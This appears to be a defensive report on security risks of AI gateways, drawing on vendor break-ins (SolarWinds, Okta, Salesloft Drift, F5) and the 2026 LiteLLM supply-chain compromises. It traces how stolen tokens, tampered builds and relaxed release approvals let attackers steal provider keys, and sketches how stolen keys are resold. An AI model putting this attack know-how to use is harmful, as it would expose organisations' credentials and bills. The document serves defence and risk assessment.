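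Cloudflare found no sign that criminals had used the bug. That conclusion is strongest for the last ten days, for which it still had a log of 1% of requests. For the four and a half months before that, it had only hourly totals and crash records, and a careful attacker might not have shown up in those.

One of Cloudflare's reasons for thinking the damage was limited would not apply to an AI gateway. By its count, requests to fetch a page outnumbered requests that submit data, such as a completed form, by about 100 to 1. The most sensitive text usually travels in submitted data, so little of it was in memory to leak. Programs normally send prompts to a model as submitted data, so almost every request to an AI gateway would put such text in memory, where the same bug could leak it.

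### Cloud access security brokers

By the early 2010s many companies kept files and customer records in cloud services that staff could open from home or on a phone. When they did, the traffic bypassed the proxy at the edge of the office network. In 2012 the research firm Gartner introduced the term "cloud access security broker" for products that addressed this problem, and start-ups such as Netskope, Skyhigh Networks and Adallom built early versions. The brokers can work in three ways, and many products combine them.

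| Mode | How it works | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward proxy | Company devices send their traffic through the broker, which decrypts it with an installed root certificate | Approved and unapproved services, while people use them | Personal devices, and apps that reject the broker's certificates |
| Reverse proxy | The company's login system routes users of an approved service through the broker | Live use of that service, even from personal devices | Unapproved services, and often apps that run outside a browser |
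| Connection to the service's own interface (API) | The cloud service lets the broker read its files, settings and activity records | Stored data, including files older than the broker | Unapproved services, and anything the interface does not expose |

Suppose Osei uploads a customer list to the company's online storage and shares it publicly. A forward proxy could block the upload from the company laptop, but traffic from Osei's personal phone would not pass through it. A reverse proxy could catch the upload from a browser on either device. A broker connected to the storage service's interface would find the file whichever device Osei used and could remove the public link, but usually only after the file had been exposed for a while.

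The interface connection doesn't intercept traffic, so it avoids the problems with root certificates and weak encryption. Instead, it requires standing permission to read the company's stored files. Someone who steals that permission, for example by breaking into the security vendor, can copy the files without waiting for an employee to open them. A thief can likewise use the provider keys in an AI gateway without intercepting any traffic.

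Larger companies soon bought many of the start-ups. Microsoft acquired Adallom in 2015, and McAfee completed its purchase of Skyhigh Networks in 2018. In 2019 Gartner introduced the term "secure access service edge" (SASE) for suites that combine networking with security functions, including web inspection, CASB features and remote access to internal systems. Customers had fewer products to manage and one set of rules, but they came to depend on one vendor for several kinds of access, so a flaw in that vendor's login system could affect more than web traffic.

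### What AmberWolf found in 2025

David Cash and Richard Warren, of the security firm AmberWolf, spent seven months examining products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point, three vendors of such suites. They concentrated on the remote-access component, often called zero trust network access, which is meant to check the user and the device before connecting them to an internal application.

The most severe flaw was in Zscaler's login process, according to *Multiple ZTNA Products Authentication Bypass* from FortiGuard Labs, which is part of Zscaler's competitor Fortinet. When an employee signs in, the employer's login system sends Zscaler a digitally signed statement identifying them. Zscaler did not verify the signature properly, so an attacker could forge a statement and pose as an employee.

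Check Point's product had a different weakness. GCVE (2025) records that unauthorised people may have been able to reach log files that the product uploaded during troubleshooting. GCVE classes the flaw partly as a use of hard-coded credentials, which are login details written into the software. The logs were meant to help support staff, but Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* notes that the server also contained material for logging in.

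Netskope's flaw was that its software could enrol new devices with a fixed token shared across the whole customer organisation, so anyone who obtained the token could impersonate a user. Vishal C E (2025), writing for the security vendor SecPod, warned that the flaws in the three vendors' products could let attackers impersonate users across multiple organisations.

Cash and Warren (2025), in *Zero Trust, Total Bust*, also demonstrated ways to reach websites that the products were supposed to block. They showed that an attacker could use the security software installed on a company's laptops to gain greater control of a laptop, or to execute code on any device that connected to a malicious server.

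Their talk was subtitled "breaking into thousands of cloud-based VPNs with one bug" (a VPN, or virtual private network, is an older means of remote access). Forrester points out that AmberWolf did not carry out such an attack, although one on that scale would have been possible. CISA's assessment in the GCVE (2025) record of the Zscaler flaw lists no known exploitation. The research is therefore good evidence that a single flaw could have exposed many customers at once, but it doesn't show that any of them suffered a loss this way.

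### The case for inspecting traffic anyway

Malware also uses encryption, so unless the company decrypts the traffic, a stolen file going to a criminal's server can look much like a visit to an ordinary website. TechTarget's *HTTPS interception gets a bad rap; now what?* describes encrypted traffic as a blind spot for companies that follow the advice against interception. US-CERT also accepted that some organisations would conclude after a risk assessment that they needed interception.

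Durumeric and colleagues measured the harm to connections but not how many infections inspection stopped, so we can't tell from their data whether the average company was better or worse off. They made a stronger case against interception by antivirus programs, which already run on the computer and can examine its files and the browser's memory. A network appliance has no such access, so its maker can more plausibly argue that it must decrypt traffic to check it.

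Defenders can also point to repairs. Fortinet, Avast and Qustodio fixed some of the problems that Durumeric and colleagues reported, though other manufacturers never replied. Zscaler fixed its flaw on the day AmberWolf reported it, and quickly fixed it again when it briefly returned several days later. Cloudflare switched off the main cause of its leak within 47 minutes and finished the work worldwide in under seven hours. Forrester uses the Zscaler case to argue that cloud services have an advantage, because one vendor can protect all its customers at once, while hundreds or thousands of organisations may have to act to fix a flaw in equipment on their own premises.

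That argument is convincing for flaws on the vendor's own servers, but weaker where customers have to change their own set-up, because the vendor cannot do that for them. Fast repair also does not help with data that has already leaked, and Cloudflare's bug had been leaking data for almost five months before Ormandy reported it.

### How far the comparison with AI gateways goes

An AI gateway shares the weakness that US-CERT described. Osei's coding assistant can verify its connection to the gateway, but it relies on the gateway to connect securely to the inference provider. A company that buys a gateway therefore has the same reason to test it with faulty certificates and ask about its default settings. If the gateway is hosted, the company also depends on the vendor to keep one customer's text out of another's answers, which Cloudflare failed to do for a small share of its traffic.

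The gateway, however, does not need to impersonate another server, because the assistant's settings name it as the destination. Administrators therefore don't have to install a root certificate that can be used to authenticate any website. A thief who stole the private key for the gateway's own certificate could try to pose as that gateway, but not as Osei's bank. The dangers that Superfish exposed return if a company instead monitors AI use with an inspection proxy, for example by decrypting visits to chatbot websites.

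The interception studies probably also overstate the risk of weak encryption for gateways. A web proxy has to connect to almost any site its users choose, including badly maintained ones, so its maker may allow outdated encryption to keep those sites working. A gateway usually connects to a short list of inference providers its operator has chosen, so there is little reason for it to support outdated encryption.

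An AI gateway is more sensitive than a web proxy because of the text it carries. Many web requests contain little more than an address and some cookies, and an eavesdropper may need to collect a lot of them to learn what someone is working on. Each request from a coding assistant repeats the conversation so far, so someone who captures one late in Osei's session could read most of an afternoon's work.

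Private matters are also harder to exempt from inspection at an AI gateway. A company can set its web proxy to leave banking and health websites encrypted, because the proxy can recognise them by their addresses. An employee's questions to a model about a medical diagnosis and a failed invoice export go to the same address, so the gateway would have to read both to tell them apart.

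## How break-ins at security vendors reached their customers

AmberWolf's research showed that one flaw in a vendor's product could have exposed many customers at once, but it did not show that anyone had used the flaw that way. Four break-ins that became public between 2020 and 2025 give better evidence of what happens to customers. The attackers used a different route in each: a software update, diagnostic files, a connected application, and stolen source code.

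Only two of the four suppliers, Okta and F5, are strictly security companies. SolarWinds sells network management software, and Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Salesloft is included here because several of its customers were security vendors, so the thieves also obtained text that those vendors' customers had written.

### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment, so it usually runs deep inside the network with broad access. SolarWinds signs its updates digitally so customers can confirm that an update came from SolarWinds and that nobody changed it on the way. The attackers changed the program before SolarWinds signed it, so the altered updates passed this check.

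Programmers write source code, and an automated build system turns it into the program that customers install. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the attackers planted a tool in the build system and left the stored source code unchanged. The tool inserted a backdoor (a hidden way in), which investigators named SUNBURST, while Orion was being built, so someone reviewing the source code would not have found it. The attackers tested the method in October 2019 and then put the backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020.

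SolarWinds could not establish how the attackers first got in, but it thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and tricking an employee. It found that they had been inside its development systems and email for at least nine months before the October 2019 test. They therefore had about 23 months or more before the security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020, the date given in the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted at the time that FireEye was itself a victim. FireEye published a detailed analysis of how the attackers had used Orion to enter its network.

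Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions of SolarWinds' software, and some press reports gave this as the number of victims. SolarWinds estimated that servers at fewer than 100 customers had communicated with the attackers, based on a sample of DNS records, which show the internet names a server has looked up. Some of the other customers never installed the update, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers.

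The US government reached a similar conclusion to SolarWinds, which had an obvious interest in reporting a low number. In a joint statement with the FBI and other agencies, CISA (2021) said that about 18,000 customers were affected and that the attackers had intruded further into the systems of "a much smaller number". Investigators had by then identified fewer than ten federal agencies in that smaller group. The statement described the campaign as intelligence gathering, probably by Russia. Spies with particular targets have good reason to leave everyone else alone, because each extra intrusion makes them more likely to be caught.

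A company that hosts its own AI gateway installs updates from the gateway's maker. In 2026, attackers distributed malicious versions of both LiteLLM, an AI gateway, and Trivy, a security scanner.

### Login tokens in Okta's support files

Okta runs login systems for other companies. When an employee signs in, the browser receives a session token, a string of characters that shows the employee has logged in. Anyone who copies a valid token can usually use the account without the password or a second check.

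Okta (2023) explained that its support staff routinely ask customers with login problems for a HAR file, a recording of what a browser sent and received, and that these files can contain session tokens. The attacker used tokens from uploaded files to get into customers' accounts without breaking into Okta's login service, which was separate from its support system.

In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the break-in to a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks the attacker most likely got them by breaking into the employee's personal Google account or personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023,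 the attacker opened files from 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers, and used tokens in the files to take over sessions at five of them.

The password manager company 1Password was the first customer to warn Okta, reporting suspicious activity on 29 September, one day after the attacker got in. But Okta suspected that malware or a phishing attack had hit 1Password. The security company BeyondTrust made its own report on 2 October.

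Okta's investigators missed the evidence in their logs for 14 days because they were checking which support cases the attacker had opened. Opening a file from inside a case creates one type of log entry, but the attacker had gone straight to a separate "Files" tab, which creates another. On 13 October BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the attacker had used, and three days later Okta found the stolen account by searching for that address. Investigators who rely on a gateway's log to reconstruct an incident could likewise have the right log and search it for the wrong thing.

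Okta's count of affected people was also too low at first. Bradbury, in *October Customer Support Security Incident*, reported that the attacker had downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. Okta had recreated the attacker's report with a filter on, and staff didn't notice until a November review that the attacker's file was larger than theirs. Many of the people listed manage their own company's Okta accounts, so the list would help someone trick them into giving up a login.

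### How a website chatbot exposed security companies

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept sales records and, in some cases, support requests. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that let it use the customer's Salesforce account without a password.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access from March to June 2025 to the company's account on GitHub, where its programmers store code. They copied code and looked for secrets. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either.

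*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, about five months after the intrusion began. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because they used a connection that each customer had approved.

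According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline of its part of the theft, the attacker logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August. The attacker spent parts of the next two days finding out what the account contained, how many records there were, and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copy job. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

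Zscaler lost contact details and text from some support cases, including problem descriptions and notes on how staff had resolved them. It had found no misuse of the data, according to *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* (Curry, 2025). The thieves also reached Palo Alto Networks, another large security vendor. Neither Cloudflare nor Zscaler found any intrusion into the products it sells.

A Google analyst said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The attackers had written a program to steal data from each one. The security company Sophos (2025) also used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. Sophos said this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

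### F5's stolen source code and flaw reports

F5's BIG-IP equipment sits in front of an organisation's applications, distributes traffic among servers and controls who gets in. *Threat Brief*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, reported more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that F5's customers included 85% of the Fortune 500.

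F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a government had long-term access to its systems. They had taken parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. A manufacturer can normally prepare a fix for such flaws before outsiders know where to look, but the theft took away that head start. F5 told the public on 15 October, more than two months later. According to its regulatory filing, the US Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was warranted.

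Unnamed people whom F5 had briefed told reporters that the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, contrary to the advice it gives customers. After securing their access, the hackers reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year. Companies often delete logs, which are expensive to keep, after about a year, so the evidence of the hackers' entry could disappear while they waited. F5 declined to comment. Sources also blamed Chinese state hackers, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5 was less specific about the cause, conceding only that "our controls were uneven".

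When F5 disclosed the theft in October 2025, it knew of no attacks that used the stolen flaw reports. In March 2026, attackers were exploiting a BIG-IP flaw that F5 had first published on the day of that disclosure. F5 had originally described the flaw as a way to crash the equipment, but that month it learned that attackers could use the flaw to run their own programs on it. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives the original severity score as 7.5 out of 10, and F5 raised it to 9.8. A customer who put off the October repair because the flaw seemed to threaten only downtime was in much more danger than the original rating suggested.

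Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) explains that the October patch worked. But F5 did not say when the attacks began, so some customers may have installed the patch too late. The attackers had also interfered with the program that BIG-IP uses to detect tampering.

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)*, from an insurer's security business, concludes that attackers appear to have used the stolen data to develop the attack. The timing fits, but it is also plausible that they found the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, which anyone can do once a manufacturer releases a fix. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a different BIG-IP flaw that attackers were exploiting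 in September 2026. Stolen source code could have helped someone find that flaw, but this is also uncertain because people find flaws in BIG-IP without the source code.

### How many customers the attackers exploited

| | SolarWinds | Okta | Salesloft Drift | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What customers trusted it with | Monitoring their internal networks | Staff logins, and diagnostic files | Standing access to sales and support records | Control of traffic to their applications |
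| How the attacker entered | Unknown | A service account's password, probably taken from an employee's personal account or device | The company's GitHub account, by unexplained means | Reportedly through F5's own exposed software |
| Time before discovery | At least 23 months | One day until a customer's warning, 18 days until Okta found the stolen account | About five months, including 12 days of thefts from customers | Reportedly more than a year and a half |
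| Customers exposed | Up to 18,000 | 134 through their files, and nearly all through the contact list | More than 700, potentially | Potentially all BIG-IP users, plus a small percentage named in stolen notes |
| Customers known to be exploited | Fewer than 100, by the company's estimate | 5 | Hundreds, according to Cloudflare | None known in October 2025; no public count for the 2026 attacks |

The share of exposed customers whom the attackers went on to exploit varies widely. The SolarWinds attackers exploited under 0.6% of the customers who had downloaded an update, and the Okta attacker exploited about 4% of the customers whose files the attacker had opened. The Drift thieves may have taken data from most of the organisations they could reach. The SolarWinds and Okta percentages aren't quite comparable, because they count different kinds of exposure.

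Differences in effort probably explain much of the gap. Spying on an organisation through Orion took skilled people, who had to choose targets and avoid notice in each network. The Drift thieves could run the same program against every Salesforce account, and at Cloudflare the final copying took three minutes. The low SolarWinds figure is therefore a poor guide to the theft of a hosted AI gateway's stored logs, where one program could search every customer's prompts. AI agents also reduce the effort of following up, as they did in the 34-hour theft of login tokens that Anthropic described.

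### Secrets in text collected for another purpose

Okta asked customers for browser recordings to fix login problems, and the recordings contained working logins. Some Cloudflare customers pasted passwords or keys into support requests while describing a fault, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. The customer information stolen from F5 was mostly internal notes about dealings with customers, which can include troubleshooting details. Staff at all three companies handled this material in ordinary support or engineering work, so it had less protection than a system built to store passwords would normally get.

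Larsen and colleagues concluded that the Drift thieves mainly wanted credentials. They saw the thieves search the stolen records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud service, which are easy to find because many begin with the letters AKIA. The thieves also used TruffleHog, a free program that security staff run to find secrets left in their own files. Google advised the victims to search the same records with the same kind of tool and cancel any credentials they found.

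Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But that count covers only credentials Cloudflare had issued. If a customer had pasted in its own database password, Cloudflare could not change it and might not recognise it as a password. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had ever shared through the support system as compromised.

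An AI gateway's logs would be a richer source than any of these. A support case contains a password only if someone pasted it there, but a gateway that keeps full text would also store passwords nobody chose to share, such as the database password in Osei's configuration file.

The text can also move from the gateway into the vendor's customer support system, the kind of system that attackers broke into at Okta. Suppose the gateway is hosted and Osei's assistant keeps stalling. An administrator at Osei's company sends the gateway's vendor a log of the failed session, and support staff attach it to a case. The support system now holds a copy of the database password, which different staff and connected applications may be able to read. A promise not to store prompts on the gateway might not apply to that copy, and deleting the gateway's logs would not remove it.

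### Whether security vendors leave customers worse off

These cases give some reason to think that companies would be safer with fewer security products. One theft from Salesloft gave the attackers access to hundreds of organisations that they would otherwise have had to break into one at a time. A trusted vendor can also cause widespread damage without any attacker, as CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in 2024.

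Security companies also did much of the detecting. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, BeyondTrust supplied the clue Okta needed, and Google's analysts published the internet addresses that let Drift's customers search their logs for signs of the thieves. When one customer of a shared product discovers an intrusion, all the others can act on it, as when FireEye's discovery let thousands of organisations remove a backdoor that few of them could have found.

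That benefit depends on having at least one very capable customer, and even capable customers miss intrusions. Cloudflare, which sells security services, did not notice the intruder in its Salesforce account until it was told. The SolarWinds attackers had been sending out the backdoor for about nine months before FireEye reported it.

The alternatives available to customers also matter. A company that leaves Okta still has to check who is logging in. If it runs its own system, it avoids the risk of a break-in at Okta's support desk but has to find and repair flaws itself, which many companies would do less well. A large company that drops BIG-IP still needs something to direct traffic to its applications, either a competing product or a home-made one with weaknesses of its own. By contrast, a company can sell its products without giving a website chatbot permission to read its support cases.

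Some customers avoided harm while still using the vendor's product. Sophos used Drift but did not connect it to Salesforce. Organisations that installed the compromised Orion update on a server without internet access had the backdoor on their network, but the attackers could not use it. Limiting what the product could connect to helped in both cases, and customers can often do this themselves.

Four well-known break-ins can't show how often security vendors are broken into. These cases are well known because they were serious, while vendors that nobody has broken into don't make the news, and some intrusions probably remain undiscovered. The percentages for SolarWinds and Okta describe what happened to customers after a break-in, so they don't help estimate how likely a break-in is.

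To find out whether a type of product makes companies safer, a researcher would have to follow similar companies with and without it over the same period and count all the breaches in each group, including those that had nothing to do with the vendor. Insurers are well placed to do this because they can record which products their policyholders use and which policyholders later make claims. Their figures could still be misleading because companies that expect to be attacked tend to buy more protection. A product could therefore be associated with more breaches even if it prevents some.

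## How attackers have broken into AI gateways

Attackers compromised the supply chain of the open-source gateway LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and October. Each time, they published a version that stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it. Any popular program can carry malware like this, so these attacks are evidence of a risk specific to gateways only if the attackers gained something from LiteLLM that they could not have got from another widely used package.

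### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program that searches software for known security flaws. Thousands of projects run it automatically when they build a new version. A scanner needs permission to read files and settings across the build system, which makes a compromised one an excellent tool for stealing credentials, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. The attack moved from Trivy to LiteLLM in four steps.

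1. In late February, an intruder stole an access token from the Trivy project. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, announced the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
2. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to spread malicious versions of Trivy. Among other changes, it replaced 76 of the 77 labelled releases of a component that runs Trivy on GitHub. The altered component stole secrets and then ran the usual scan, so its output looked normal.
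3. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy, which stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish new versions. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates this step to 24 March.
4. At 10:39 UTC that day, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install software. They uploaded version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

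*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that made the theft possible. All the build steps shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read credentials meant for the publishing step. Those credentials were long-lived. The build system also wasn't set to use a fixed version of Trivy, so it accepted a new one without anybody checking it. Either separating the steps or keeping Trivy at a fixed version would probably have stopped this theft.

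The attackers skipped LiteLLM's release process and uploaded their own copy of the package, leaving the main public source code unchanged. A programmer who carefully read that code on GitHub before installing LiteLLM would have found nothing wrong. The same was true of SolarWinds, although those attackers did not skip the company's release process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, warns about this kind of mismatch between a project's source code and the package it distributes.

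### What the malware took and how a bug exposed it

The malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including keys for AI models, passwords for databases, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's and left a backdoor on some machines. The official advisory told anyone who had run the package to assume that every credential the package could reach was exposed (forwarded to a security mailing list by Schaumann, 2026, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*).

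In version 1.82.7, the malware was inside the gateway part of the package, so it ran only when a program loaded that part. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever the computer started any Python program, so installing the package was enough to trigger it, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. The first version would mostly have caught people running LiteLLM as a gateway. The attackers broadened it within 15 minutes, which suggests that they cared more about infecting many computers than about targeting gateways.

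The second version also had a bug that made it keep starting new copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory and crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher, found the malware while testing an add-on for the code editor Cursor. The add-on had installed LiteLLM as a component. Trend Micro estimates that without the bug the malware could have run for days or weeks before anyone noticed, and notes that security software did not discover it.

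### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the malicious LiteLLM packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, from the first upload until the index blocked downloads. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI ran the servers and published a breakdown. By its account, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so nobody had alerted PyPI by the 40-minute mark. Trend Micro's estimate of about three hours and Willison's "just a few hours" both fit PyPI's timeline.

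A company that checked its records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an installation in the almost two hours that followed. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a longer period than its own estimate.

HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported that PyPI responded by blocking the entire package, so for a time nobody could download any version, including the safe ones.

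### Downloads, exposed organisations and victims

PyPI counted a little over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions. The 95 million downloads a month cited in many accounts of the attack are LiteLLM's normal traffic. PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching whatever version was newest. The rest had presumably requested a specific older version, which protected them.

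Even the 119,000 figure counts downloads rather than victims. Build systems download the same package repeatedly, and security researchers download malicious packages to study them. The count could also miss some computers, because a company can download a package once and install it on many machines from its own copy.

In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported much more alarming numbers in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, but wrote more cautiously in the summary that the malicious releases "may have exposed" those credentials. The numbers came from an analysis of data that the thieves had collected. The security company SOCRadar found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions were published. If the total was 2,500, only about 125 organisations first appeared afterwards. Some of the others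 may have lost more secrets through LiteLLM, but their first exposure cannot have come from it.

Corgea (2026), another security company, also cautioned against blaming LiteLLM alone. It cited a separate count by StepSecurity of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, covering the whole campaign from 19 to 24 March. Corgea describes the widely repeated figure of 434,000 as a count of build pipelines, while SOCRadar describes it as a count of captured files, and a single pipeline could produce many files.

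These figures don't show how many organisations suffered further harm. When Trend Micro wrote its account, the story was still developing and nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen credentials before PyPI removed the packages. This is hard to confirm because a company that finds an intruder using one of its keys often can't tell where the key leaked. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

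### Why almost any popular package would have served in March

TeamPCP does not seem to have chosen LiteLLM because it was a gateway. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The group also attacked Checkmarx's security scanner, KICS, and infected 28 JavaScript packages in under a minute. PyPI reports that the Trivy theft also led to malicious versions of a second Python package, from the communications company Telnyx. Those versions stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's.

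PyPI describes a cycle that explains this spread. Malware in one package steals publishing tokens from programmers' computers, and the attackers use those tokens to put malware in other packages. Any package that many programmers install is therefore a good target, whatever it does.

LiteLLM offers its gateway as a Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of a program together with the components it needs. Companies that ran the official image were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components and did not rely on the malicious packages. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected. Many of the people at risk were using LiteLLM as a library inside another program. SOCRadar names several popular tools for building AI software, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, that could install LiteLLM as a component, so some victims may never have heard of it.

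A company that had installed its gateway directly from PyPI that morning was worse off than most, because the malware looked for AI keys in a computer's settings, and on a gateway it could have found the keys for every provider the company used. Trend Micro calls gateways "high-value collateral" for this reason. LiteLLM's role as a gateway could therefore have increased some victims' losses in March, but it does not explain why the attack happened.

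### The October release that LiteLLM signed itself

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, started signing its Docker images, began replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones, and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. But on 21 October, its new release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, traces this attack to a mistake in May. Someone had put a configuration file in a public code repository, and the file contained the master key to a system LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

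More than four months later, on 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the agent system. LiteLLM had built the system as an experiment in letting agents propose changes to its code, and had given it a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. A token for a limited account would have been enough for the agents. The owner's token gave the intruder full control of all LiteLLM's code repositories, and the intruder then collected tokens belonging to two engineers.

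LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could start one and any other engineer could approve it. The intruder used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

In its first report on the incident, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's later account, which corrects parts of the earlier updates, suggests those controls were much less independent. They acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the intruder relax or remove the approval rule anyway. They think the intruder used separate tokens mainly to keep suspicious entries out of the logs.

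The malicious version carried a genuine signature, as SolarWinds' altered updates had, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that needs no stored key, which leaves thieves no key to copy and use elsewhere. That change alone wouldn't have helped in October, because the intruder used the official system to sign the malicious version.

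Both attacks started with credentials that their owners already knew were exposed. Aqua Security replaced its credentials too slowly in March, and LiteLLM never cancelled its master key.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that let the attackers in | Trivy credentials that Aqua Security had not fully replaced | A master key that LiteLLM had not cancelled |
| How the malicious version reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own release system published it |
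| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Unaffected | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| AI keys within the malware's reach | Those in a computer's settings | Those in settings and in the gateway's own database |

### What the October thieves wanted

The October malware was better suited to gateways. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that it stole the provider keys LiteLLM stores, as well as cloud and AI credentials found elsewhere on the computer. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that it took the provider keys from the gateway's database and also collected passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI programming tools.

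Users of the official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time they were among the most exposed. Cornelißen reports that the malicious image appeared under several standard labels, including "latest" and "main-stable". An operator who had chosen the stable version could therefore have received the malware by updating that morning. LiteLLM says customers of its private enterprise edition were unaffected.

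Jensen and Wang found that the intruder also entered several of LiteLLM's own internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to inference providers.

The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to findings from Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker checked which AI models each account could use. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

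LiteLLM's role as a gateway therefore mattered more in October than in March, though the intruder did not get in through the gateway. The agent system was separate from it, and any software company could leave an exposed key active by mistake. Another popular package could also have delivered malware that stole Amazon credentials, but an ordinary package does not normally come with a database of provider keys. It is unclear how much the thieves gained from those databases, because the 49,000 downloads include people who used LiteLLM only as a library and had no such database.

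### Why a stolen provider key is worth money

A thief with a provider key can run expensive models at the owner's expense until the owner or the provider notices. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking" when criminals do it through stolen cloud accounts. Amazon's cloud service also sells access to AI models, so a stolen Amazon credential can serve the same purpose.

The thief can also sell the access. Suppose a stolen key can be used to run up $10,000 in charges before the account reaches its monthly limit, and the thief sells that use at a third of the official price. The thief takes in about $3,300 with almost no costs, and the owner may owe the provider $10,000. Buyers don't need to see the key, because the thief can put it behind a reselling service and give each buyer a separate login. Such a service could easily offer the low prices that attract people to resellers, though a low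 price does not prove that a reseller uses stolen keys.

Some criminals value a stolen key more for the account's good reputation than for the free use. A provider that bans an attacker's own account may not recognise the same person using a paying company's key. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen key in this way to attack other organisations. The company that owns the key may have to explain to the provider, and perhaps to the police, why the attacks came from its account.

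A gateway's keys are more useful to thieves than the keys on a programmer's laptop. The gateway holds one key for each provider, and each key must allow enough spending for the whole company, which makes theft harder to notice. If a thief spent $2,000 using the personal key of a programmer who normally spends $50 a month, the increase would be obvious. The same theft would add only 5% to a company's monthly bill of $40,000, and might be mistaken for a busy month.

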